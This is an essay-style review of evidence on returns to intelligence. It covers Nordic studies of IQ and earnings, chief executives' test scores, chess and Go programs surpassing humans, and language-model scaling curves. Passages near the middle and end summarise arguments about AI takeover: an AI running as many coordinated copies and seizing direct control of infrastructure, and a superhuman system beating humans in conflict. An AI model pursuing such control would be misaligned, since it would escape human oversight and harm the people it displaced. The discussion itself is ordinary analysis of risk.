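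Very able people may go on gaining from their ability even if many of the top jobs go to less able people who did unusually well, because there are so many people with an IQ of 100. Only 1 in 100 of them gets a top job, perhaps through an inheritance or a lucky break, but that is enough to fill eight of the 15 places. The three people with an IQ of 130 in those jobs cannot raise the average IQ much. The blog post *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) makes this point about the Swedish figures.

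The modest level of the Swedish plateau is unsurprising for the same reason. Suppose ability and a suitable measure of earnings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. People z standard deviations above the mean in earnings will then average rz standard deviations above the mean in ability. The top 1 per cent of earners average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in earnings. With a correlation of 0.4, their average ability would be 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 116, even though each extra point of IQ in this model raises expected earnings by the same amount.

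Luck of this ordinary kind lowers the average ability of top earners, but the line goes flat only if luck matters more at the top than lower down. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which it does. In the model, workers go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled workers succeed often but have little room to improve, so early luck helps them less. Moderately skilled workers are far more common, and a few of them reach the very top through a run of successes. When the effect of earlier successes is strong enough, the most successful workers are on average less skilled than those slightly below them, even though greater skill still helps every worker.

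Something other than ability clearly raised pay in the Swedish financial industry. *Since You're So Rich, You Must* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that the industry's wages grew extraordinarily over several decades, while the measured talent of its workers did not improve, either on average or at the top.

Estimating returns means comparing the earnings of people with different test scores. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of what higher test scores are worth, reports that Lindqvist and colleagues did this with Swedish conscripts grouped by score. Earnings rose most steeply with test score among the lowest-scoring men, and at a roughly constant rate across the other groups. Returns therefore diminished at the bottom of the scale but did not plateau at the top.

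### Finland and Norway

Within weeks of the Swedish result, the economist Marko Terviö tried to repeat it with data from Finland, which also tests its conscripts. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) uses the test scores of several hundred thousand Finnish men and their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study.

Terviö calculated the average ability of Finnish men at each income, and the curve looked almost the same as the Swedish one for nine-tenths of the range. It was flat until about the 40th percentile of earnings and then rose without reaching a plateau. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored 8 percentiles higher, on average, than men at the 80th, and the top 1 per cent scored 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th. He also calculated average earnings at each level of ability. These rose in a nearly straight line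 from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability and slightly more steeply after that.

The published version of this work, by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, adds Norway and covers more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports that the slope between test scores and income was steepest at the top in both countries, whether income was averaged by score or score by income. Top earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with middle incomes. Almost no top earners had the lowest scores, although some men with high scores had very low incomes.

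Nobody has explained why Sweden is different. Terviö called it a mystery and offered some guesses. Rich Swedes may take more of their income as capital gains, which the Swedish wage figures leave out. Swedish men took the test before their service began, and perhaps more of the future top earners didn't try. Neither guess is very satisfying, because the problem would have to affect only the top tenth of earners. The Swedish plateau may be real, but it does not appear in two very similar countries, and even if it did, it would not show zero returns to ability.

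Terviö also mentions a Finnish study of inventors, in which about 7 per cent of the men with the highest scores in visual and spatial reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who scored below the median. Patents are a better measure than pay of whether people have made something new.

### Chief executives

Chief executives decide what thousands of other people do, so their test scores are evidence of how far intelligence brings power. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) uses Swedish conscription records to compare chief executives with more than a million other men. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, about one standard deviation above the mean. He was in the top 5 per cent when cognitive ability was combined with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as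 persistence and emotional stability. These scores are high but not exceptional. For every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive but never ran a large company.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses figures like these in a wider argument, made with Ben Edelman, about long-term planning. He reasons that if people were still below the point where returns diminish, those with far more mental ability than usual would have a distinct advantage as chief executives and leaders, but they don't seem to. He adds that mathematicians and scientists probably score higher than chief executives, although chief executives make decisions with wider effects.

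The low average is weaker evidence than it seems. Let z be a man's ability in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose that his chance of becoming a chief executive is proportional to eᶻ, so that every 15 points of IQ multiply it by 2.7. The number of men at each level of ability is proportional to e^(−z²/2). The number of chief executives at each level is then proportional to

e^(−z²/2) · e^z, which is proportional to e^(−(z−1)²/2)

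In this model, the IQs of chief executives follow a bell curve with the same spread as the general population's but an average one standard deviation higher, at 115, which matches the average for chief executives in Sweden. A man with an IQ of 145 is then 20 times as likely to become a chief executive as a man with an IQ of 100, and a man with an IQ of 160 is 55 times as likely. Each extra IQ point raises the chance by more than the last, at least until the chance gets close to 100 per cent.

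But a threshold could produce the same average. If nobody with an IQ below about 105 ever became a chief executive, and extra ability above that made no difference to a person's chances, the average would again be 115. So the average alone supports neither Barak nor his critics.

The spread of scores helps to distinguish between the two models. The middle half of chief executives would span about 20 IQ points in the first model and 11 in the second, the threshold model. Terviö reports that the middle half of the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners spans 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 to 14 points, which is closer to the threshold model's figure. This suggests that the chance of reaching the top rises very quickly through the average range of scores and more slowly, in proportion, above it. The spread may be narrow partly because the test cannot distinguish between the ablest men if it is too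 easy for them.

Some people who replied to Barak online said that higher IQ plainly does help in almost every job, including his examples. Another accepted that it might help chief executives very little but denied that we can infer much about machines from this. On this view, all human planners may be close together in ability compared with the range of possible planners. Luck and connections would then outweigh the differences between people, but they might not outweigh a much larger difference.

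Barak conceded that he could not rule out a jump at "IQ 1000 (or whatever the equivalent)", but he sees no evidence for one and has a theoretical reason to doubt it. Computers can run any program once they pass a fairly low level of complexity, and beyond that level, what a large system can compute no longer depends on how complex each of its parts is. But this result assumes unlimited time and memory, so one system could still solve the same problems a million times faster than another.

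### Leaders who seem too clever

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), a well-known study by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton, did find negative returns. They gave an intelligence test to 379 managers at private companies, mostly in Europe, and asked coworkers to rate how well each manager led. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and fell above that.

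These ratings measured how managers came across, not how well their teams performed, and a manager who makes excellent decisions may still come across poorly. Few of the managers had an IQ far above 120, so the downward part of the curve is based on a small group.

Perceptions still matter, because leaders have no power if nobody follows them. Simonton had predicted such a peak decades earlier. He reasoned that more intelligent leaders solve more problems but are harder to understand, and that the best balance is about 18 IQ points above the average of the people they lead. If he is right, the peak depends on the followers, and someone with an IQ of 135 might be an ideal leader for a group of engineers. It also depends on the leader being unable or unwilling to speak more simply. Someone who understood a problem well enough could explain it as a person with an IQ of 120 would. Many clever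 managers apparently don't do this, perhaps because they lack social skill, which intelligence tests do not measure.

### Are intelligence and power different things?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, much as Legg and Hutter do. Someone pointed out to him that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would then be among the most intelligent people in the world. Patel writes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

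If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that power in real life comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him authority.

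This is a sound objection to treating the two words as synonyms, but as evidence about returns it has the same weakness as Barak's. Heads of state and brilliant physicists are both very rare, and hardly any physicists try to become heads of state. Readers of the essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would achieve more of his aims with ten more IQ points. The answer to the first question is clearly no, which shows that returns are not zero everywhere. Readers disagreed about the second. One thought that a more reflective Trump would have been much worse at winning power, because he would have paused to think in debates.

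Patel still thinks intelligence is important. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that most of the benefits of a person's intelligence go to other people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. If Patel is right, studies of individual earnings understate what intelligence achieves, because they leave out the benefits to others.

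The comparison between countries can't fully support this conclusion. Rich countries have better schools, food and medicine, which raise test scores, so part of the link between wealth and IQ must come from wealth raising IQ. But the point about individuals doesn't depend on that comparison. When researchers measure success by rank, such as being in the top 1 per cent of earners, the number of places is also fixed. If everyone became twice as able, only 1 per cent of people would still be in the top 1 per cent, however much richer the country had become.

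Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI system outwitting the world. The longest reply to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the distinction between individuals and groups weakens his case. Humans have to combine different people's talents, and whoever is best at managing people ends up in charge. An AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that share goals, and it might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's skill with people.

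Patel and his critic disagree less than they seem to, since a company staffed entirely by AI is also a large group of cooperating machines. They disagree about whether such a group would still need people to grant it authority. The critic assumes that it could eventually take direct control of machinery and infrastructure. The careers of human leaders can't settle this, because every human leader has needed followers.

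### Few people at the extreme

Very high scorers are so rare that even the largest of these studies contain few of them. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and about 1 in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. The Swedish sample should therefore include about 80 men above 145 and two above 160, and the sample of about 350,000 Finns should include about 11 people above 160. Luck affects income so much that researchers can learn little from the incomes of 11 people. SMPY has more very high scorers only because it deliberately recruited them.

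Conscription tests are also poorly suited to studying the most intelligent people. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* explains that the armies designed them to check that recruits had the mental abilities that service requires. They had no need to distinguish between high and very high ability. The Swedish and Finnish armies both reduce the result to a grade from 1 to 9. The top grade is meant to start at an IQ of about 126, so a man who scores 127 gets the same grade as one who would score 160 on a harder test. Terviö got almost the same curve when he used finer scores, so in Finland at least the grading did not create or hide a plateau. However, finer scores cannot separate men who answered nearly everything correctly.

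Tests of what people have learned can have the same fault. Lubinski describes a 1928 study that followed two groups of children from age 8 to 11, one with IQs around 145 and the other around 165. The higher group learned more in every subject, and the tests would have shown a larger gap if some children in that group had not run out of questions.

A third problem arises when researchers study only people who have already been selected. Universities choose physics students partly by ability, and students admitted with lower scores usually had some other strength, such as unusual persistence. Among working physicists, lower ability therefore tends to go with greater persistence. The effects of the two partly cancel out, so ability appears to matter less than it did at admission. The same could be true of the judges, doctors and professors in the Swedish data, who all had to pass years of exams.

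Finally, people with high scores differ in what they want. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell found that 4.1 per cent of their participants had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at large or well-known companies. One member of the Duke group, who were chosen for scores that about one child in 10,000 reaches, became a professional poker player. More able people have more such choices. In a study of earnings, a professor who could have made more money in business counts as evidence that intelligence doesn't raise income.

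## Chess and Go: how far play went beyond the best humans

Programs have long played chess and Go better than any human, so the games offer a way to measure what happens above the top of the human range, which no study of people can do. The winner of a game is clear even if people disagree about what intelligence is.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure playing strength in Elo ratings, and Go players have a similar system. If player A has a rating of R_A and player B has a rating of R_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

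E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings should each score 50 per cent. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should score 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points higher should score 91 per cent. A score of 76 per cent could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, explains that a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A lead of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale of odds, and only the differences between ratings mean anything. A program's rating from games against other programs is not on quite the same scale as a person's rating from games against people. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess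 programs, think it is almost impossible to place their program on the human scale, because a human would first have to get at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

### Gains from more computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs from 1990 onwards. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had expected about 60 per doubling. Newer programs usually had better algorithms as well as faster computers, so some of the measured gain may come from better software.

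Suppose that each doubling adds exactly 70 points.

| Doublings | Computing power | Lead over the original program | Expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 70 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 140 | 69% |
| 5 | 32 | 350 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 700 | 98% |

Each doubling takes twice as much extra computing power as the one before. The first takes one extra unit and the tenth takes 512, yet the tenth raises the expected score against the original program by less than one percentage point. Returns diminish steeply, but ten doublings still turn an even match into one that the original program almost never wins. The tenth doubling also matters more against a stronger opponent. A program with ten doublings should score 60 per cent against one with nine, just as the first doubling gave against the original.

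We should expect diminishing returns because of how these programs work. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every turn. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, a game has ten possible moves at each turn, so looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million. Better software reduces the computing needed for each extra turn. In a deep search, Stockfish discards so many unpromising moves that it considers only about 1.5 per turn on average. Doubling the computing power then lets it look nearly two turns further ahead, compared with less than a third of a turn in the ten-move game.

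Programs that teach themselves follow a similar pattern. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Other researchers have trained smaller versions on the simpler games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the programs' ratings rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

Tests that hold the software fixed show that the gain per doubling also shrinks. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style program and then varied only how many searches it made before each move.

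| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the drop from 57 to 41 points per doubling may be chance, but the earlier drop from 141 to 57 is not. The whole thousandfold increase added 795 points, slightly more than ten doublings would add at 70 points each. Well over half of that gain came from the first tenfold increase.

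Older tests of other chess programs found the same decline. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, an online discussion, a user reports that the program Komodo gained 107 points when its thinking time rose from half a second to one second per move, and 81 points when it rose from two seconds to four. But a weaker program, Gaviota, kept gaining about 125 points per doubling. A gain of 120 points doubles the odds of winning, so Gaviota's odds grew roughly in proportion to its thinking time. Its returns were therefore not diminishing when measured by odds, although its rating rose only with the logarithm of its thinking time.

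### Draws near perfect play

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Stockfish's developers report that the best programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced starting positions, especially in longer games. Draws keep ratings close together. If one program wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79, it scores 58.5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 60 rating points. Without the draws, the same 19 wins and 2 losses would correspond to a lead of about 390 points. Even a program that never loses cannot get more than 35 points ahead of an opponent that draws nine games out of ten against it.

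To reduce the number of draws, testers start games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage. Stockfish's *Useful data* includes matches between versions 17 and 14, both from these positions and from balanced ones. In some of the matches, version 14 had eight times as much time. That is three doublings, so dividing the points it recovered by three gives the average gain per doubling.

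| Starting positions | Time for version 17 | Version 17's lead with equal time | Its lead when version 14 has eight times as long | Value of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | −18 | 61 |
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 108 | −15 | 41 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 46 | 39 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 72 | 7 | 21 |

(The times are for a whole game, and the programs also gain a fraction of a second with each move.)

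In the balanced 60-second games, a doubling added only 21 points, enough for an expected score of 53 per cent. The gain was nearly twice as large when games started from unbalanced positions, so draws account for much of the decline. They may not account for all of it, since the gain also shrank in the unbalanced games when the programs had longer to think.

The developers also estimated that version 14 needed about six times as much thinking time as version 17 to play equally well in the 10-second games, and about 16 times as much in the 60-second games. As the games get longer, version 17's advantage shrinks when measured in Elo points from balanced positions but grows when measured in thinking time. This is the problem with scales that Ord described, and it arises here in a case where every game has a definite result.

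Some evidence suggests that chess programs are close to a ceiling. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 470 points between February 2018 and January 2026 in the index's shortest games, but only 268 in its longest. A participant in *Doubling of time control*, another online discussion, extrapolated from tests of Komodo that at around 3,700 to 3,800 points on one rating list, the program would always draw against itself and doubling its thinking time again would add nothing, which would mean zero returns in ordinary chess.

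In small games, programs already have little room to improve. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that a program took just under three hours on one graphics card to teach itself almost perfect Hex on a nine-by-nine board. It ended up about 50 points below perfect play, so more intelligence could add at most 50 points.

### How long programs took to pass humans

*The range of human intelligence*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, puts human chess ratings at about 800 for beginners and 2,800 for the world champion. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to improve from 1,300 to 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to get most of the way from beginner to top professional level.

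Experts sometimes underestimated how quickly computers would overtake humans. Thompson and colleagues recall that in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, without any human games. It started with random play, and after three days it was far better than any human, as Yudkowsky recounts in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. Taken literally, that gap would mean odds of more than 2,000 to one in AlphaGo Zero's favor, but ratings that far apart are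 only a rough guide because the weaker player hardly ever wins.

The 25 years reflect how long it took researchers to find methods that worked and computers to become fast enough to run them. Once both were in place, a single three-day training run covered the whole human range and went well past it. Training of this kind has since become cheap. Braun's program also started from random play, and it trained for two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

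In both chess and Go, programs kept improving past the level of the best human players. If returns to intelligence fell sharply around the human level, as some sceptics predict, they should have stalled near that level.

### Games with missing pieces

Humans almost never win a game against the best chess programs, so ordinary matches can't show how large the gap is. Odds games can show this because the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, have built versions for odds games, and since 2024 these have played many of the world's best players. All the players named in the table are grandmasters, the highest title in chess.

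| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Date | Time for the human player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | March 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 3 out of 10 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9½ out of 14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3½ out of 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8½ out of 9 |
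| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9½ out of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), yet Navara won his match against Leela easily and Liang lost his nine months later. Between the matches, Leela's volunteers replaced its ordinary neural network with one trained for odds games. So programs could still improve a great deal against humans at a time when the best programs could hardly beat each other at ordinary chess. A program that always draws against an equally strong program may be close to perfect play, but it can still get better at setting problems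 that people fail to solve.

Strong players do much better when they have time to think. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, won his match with an hour per game. Caruana, then second in the world rankings, got only one draw in nine three-minute games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds versions, reported both results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Leela spent only about a second on each move against Benjamin, so it might also have done better with more time.

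A rook is worth more than a knight, but Leela can often overcome that handicap as well. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* recounts that Nakamura, one of the fastest players in the world, was surprised to lose his match. The Jerusalem games tested the same handicap in slow games against weaker players, rated 2166 on average. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) converts Leela's 71 per cent score into a rating of 2321, which matches the Elo formula. In fast games against players in the world's top 50, the same version had performed at 2909. Over 40 moves, the slow games give a player about 25 times as much time, or nearly five doublings. If the two groups of players are comparable, each doubling of human thinking time lowered Leela's rating by about 125 points.

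From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela when starting a rook ahead, and one rated about 2600 would break even when starting a knight ahead. The strongest grandmasters should therefore still beat Leela in slow games when they start a knight ahead.

A queen is usually too much to give away. Kaufman estimates that starting without one is about twice as large a handicap as starting without a rook. Leela won most of its games without a queen against very strong online players when each side had one minute for the entire game, with 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses. But the best players came out ahead when they had an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that when Leela also removed one of the opponent's knights, only Xiong beat it overall in games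 of three minutes plus a second per move, though several other grandmasters tried.

Leela can recover from a lost position only if its opponent makes mistakes. It keeps the position complicated, and its opponents win by simplifying it. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook beat it unless their moves scored at least 97 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent. Small differences in reliability add up over a game. Someone who avoids a serious mistake on 99 per cent of moves has a 67 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without one. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 96 per cent.

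The odds games are also relevant to how performance relates to power, because in most real contests the two sides start with unequal resources. A far better player can overcome a substantial disadvantage, particularly if its opponent has to hurry, but it still loses if the disadvantage is large enough.

### Chollet's argument from high IQs

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that if problem-solving depended mainly on the brain, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Since they don't, he concluded that a person's environment and culture set the limit. On his view, an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

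His description of such people is doubtful, because the highest scorers in studies of gifted children earn doctorates and patents much more often than lower scorers. In reply, Yudkowsky mostly attacks the inference from people to machines. Newton, Einstein and von Neumann did not have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and they probably had no complex mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to build on. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and in Yudkowsky's picture all humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. He suggests that the same reasoning would let us conclude that no human could walk on the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees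 don't build rockets.

Yudkowsky uses Go as a counterexample to the general rule that human achievements mark the limits of what a mind can do. He thinks no human, not even von Neumann, could have worked out how to play Go alone, without teachers or books, and then beaten the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero did it in three days. So the rule is false in general, and anyone who thinks it holds for science or politics has to explain what makes those fields different.

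AlphaGo Zero also weakens the claim that culture matters more than the individual mind. Human players inherited centuries of knowledge of Go, and the program surpassed them without using any of it. Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game from 1999 in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum. Their numbers did not make up for the difference in skill, perhaps because people share their thinking slowly. However, one game is weak evidence, and some groups work together much better than an internet forum does.

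In March 2026, Chollet compared intelligence to a ball that can only get rounder. Ordinary chess between the best programs fits this comparison well, since their play has very little room left to improve. But the best human players were much further from perfect than they may have seemed before programs overtook them. The comparison doesn't help much unless we can tell how close to perfect the play already is, and in Go people could not tell this by looking at the best humans.

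Chollet defines intelligence as the ratio of skill gained to experience, and by that measure self-taught programs are poor learners. Braun's program learned from 3.25 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so the program needed about 18 such lifetimes of experience. On this definition, superhuman play in chess and Go is not evidence of superhuman intelligence. But a program that learns inefficiently still ends up the stronger player if it can get through 18 lifetimes of practice in two and a half days.

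### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts concludes that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range of ability below it, though it doesn't try to estimate the range above. If the human range were very narrow, AI systems should pass from the level of a poor performer to that of an expert almost at once, but programs took decades to do so in chess, Go and checkers. People's results also vary enormously on other tasks. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100.

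In chess, Elo ratings can be used to compare the range of human skill with how far programs have surpassed it. Human ratings span about 2,000 points. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2021 rating of 3,547 for the program Stockfish, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. The human range is about three times as wide as that gap. The comparison is rough because humans and programs are rated against different groups of players, and because draws hold down the ratings of the best programs.

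This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's point about genes, because human brains can be nearly identical in design and still perform very differently. AI Impacts compares brains to a machine in which a random part may break. Breaking a part makes the machine worse, but it doesn't follow that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If much of the variation between people comes from harmful mutations, the width of the human range is poor evidence for either side about how hard it would be to build something better than the best human.

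### What is special about board games

Chess and Go may be unusual. AI Impacts warns that its best-documented cases are board games and that progress may look different elsewhere. Patel also complains that designers built such games to reward strategic reasoning. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can work out exactly what any legal move will do.

The last of these matters most for learning. A program can practise in a perfect copy of the game, as fast as its hardware allows, and find out who won at the end of each game. If each practice game had taken a day, as a laboratory experiment might, Braun's program would have needed about 8,900 years to play all its games one after another. Hidden information is a separate problem. Even a perfect card player loses some hands, and outside games, missing information may limit how well anyone can predict the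 future.

Outside games, Thompson and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern in weather forecasting, oil exploration and predicting how proteins fold. For proteins, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although they could find figures on computing power for only five models.

Fixed rules also limit what a stronger player can do. When Leela plays without its queen, it cannot invent a new piece to make up for the loss. Outside games, people often succeed by finding options that nobody knew existed. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design for an air conditioner to someone in 1517. Nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas, so that person could not tell from the design that the machine would cool a house. The rules of a board game are fully known and leave no such options to find. Board games may therefore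 understate how much a more intelligent agent could gain elsewhere, even though they make the necessary skill unusually easy to learn.

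## Language models: more computing power, fewer errors, longer tasks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt almost any task that people can put into words, so they are a broader test of returns to intelligence than chess or Go. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token at each point in a real text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it always gave it 0.9.

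Loss falls with computing power roughly as

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the irreducible error, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can tell from half a sentence exactly which words the writer chose next. The rest of the loss is avoidable. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much computing power, whether the model is small or large.

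*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) sets α at 0.34, a figure from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), but in their paper 0.34 is the exponent for model size. Developers with ten times as much computing power usually get the best results by making the model about three times as large and using the rest for more training data. The exponent for computing power is therefore only about half as large, at 0.17, and halving the avoidable error takes about 60 times as much computing power instead of 8.

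With an exponent of 0.17, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable error from 100 to 68. The next three tenfold increases cut it to 46, 31 and 21. Returns therefore diminish faster than those of a logarithm, which gains the same amount from every tenfold increase.

### The wall on MMLU-Pro

Shukla also predicts how much scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, can rise with more computing power. His curve reaches 90 per cent, which he treats as a rough stand-in for human-level AI, at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It levels off at about 95 per cent, which takes more than five times as many operations to reach. At 10²⁵ operations the curve is rising at a rate of 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power. The rate falls to 3 points at 10²⁶ operations and to less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. He concludes that scale alone will not lead to human-level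 AI.

The curve is based on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling needs at least three numbers (the height of the ceiling, the position of the middle and the steepness), so two models can't determine it without further assumptions. Shukla also tried several other kinds of curve and found they agreed at high computing power. But those curves all level off too, so their agreement is little evidence that a ceiling exists.

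A more basic objection is that scores on any fixed test with a maximum must flatten as they approach it. A reader made this point in an online discussion of a similar argument, adding that nobody publishes a test that models have already mastered, and that designers choose questions hard enough to keep the test useful for a while. The curves would then look much the same however fast AI was improving. Models have little room left to improve on MMLU-Pro, but Ho and colleagues found that models can keep improving after their scores on a single test level off.

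The last few percentage points of accuracy may also matter more than they seem to, because going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of wrong answers.

### IQ points per tenfold increase

A 2026 post on an online forum estimates the returns to computing power in IQ points by comparing the widths of two S-shaped curves. AI's score on a typical test rises from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10 to 90 per cent over roughly 50 IQ points. If the two curves measure the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, and a doubling is worth about 15. According to the post, the estimate for a tenfold increase could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 25 to 100 points.

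On this estimate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. The author doubts that the solar system could supply enough computing power to go much beyond 2,000. Unless research or economic growth speeds up greatly, the author expects IQs of perhaps 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, with higher ones in mathematics and programming than in subjects such as geology, where good training data is slow to produce.

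The author still thinks such systems would be very dangerous if they were in conflict with us. According to the post, a lead of 100 IQ points is enough to win reliably if the stronger side can pick problems that it can solve and its opponent cannot. If so, in a series of ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, each would reliably beat the one below it. Elo ratings work this way in chess, but nobody has shown that IQ does outside games, especially at scores no person has ever had.

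The estimate of 50 points per tenfold increase compares AI's curves for whole tests, which mix easy and hard questions, with people's curves for single questions. A mixture takes longer to master than any one question in it, so this mistake would make the estimate too low, but direct measurements suggest that it is too high. On a set of IQ questions kept off the internet, the best models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author thinks this rate is an underestimate because AI is much better at some kinds of question than at others, which lowers its total score.

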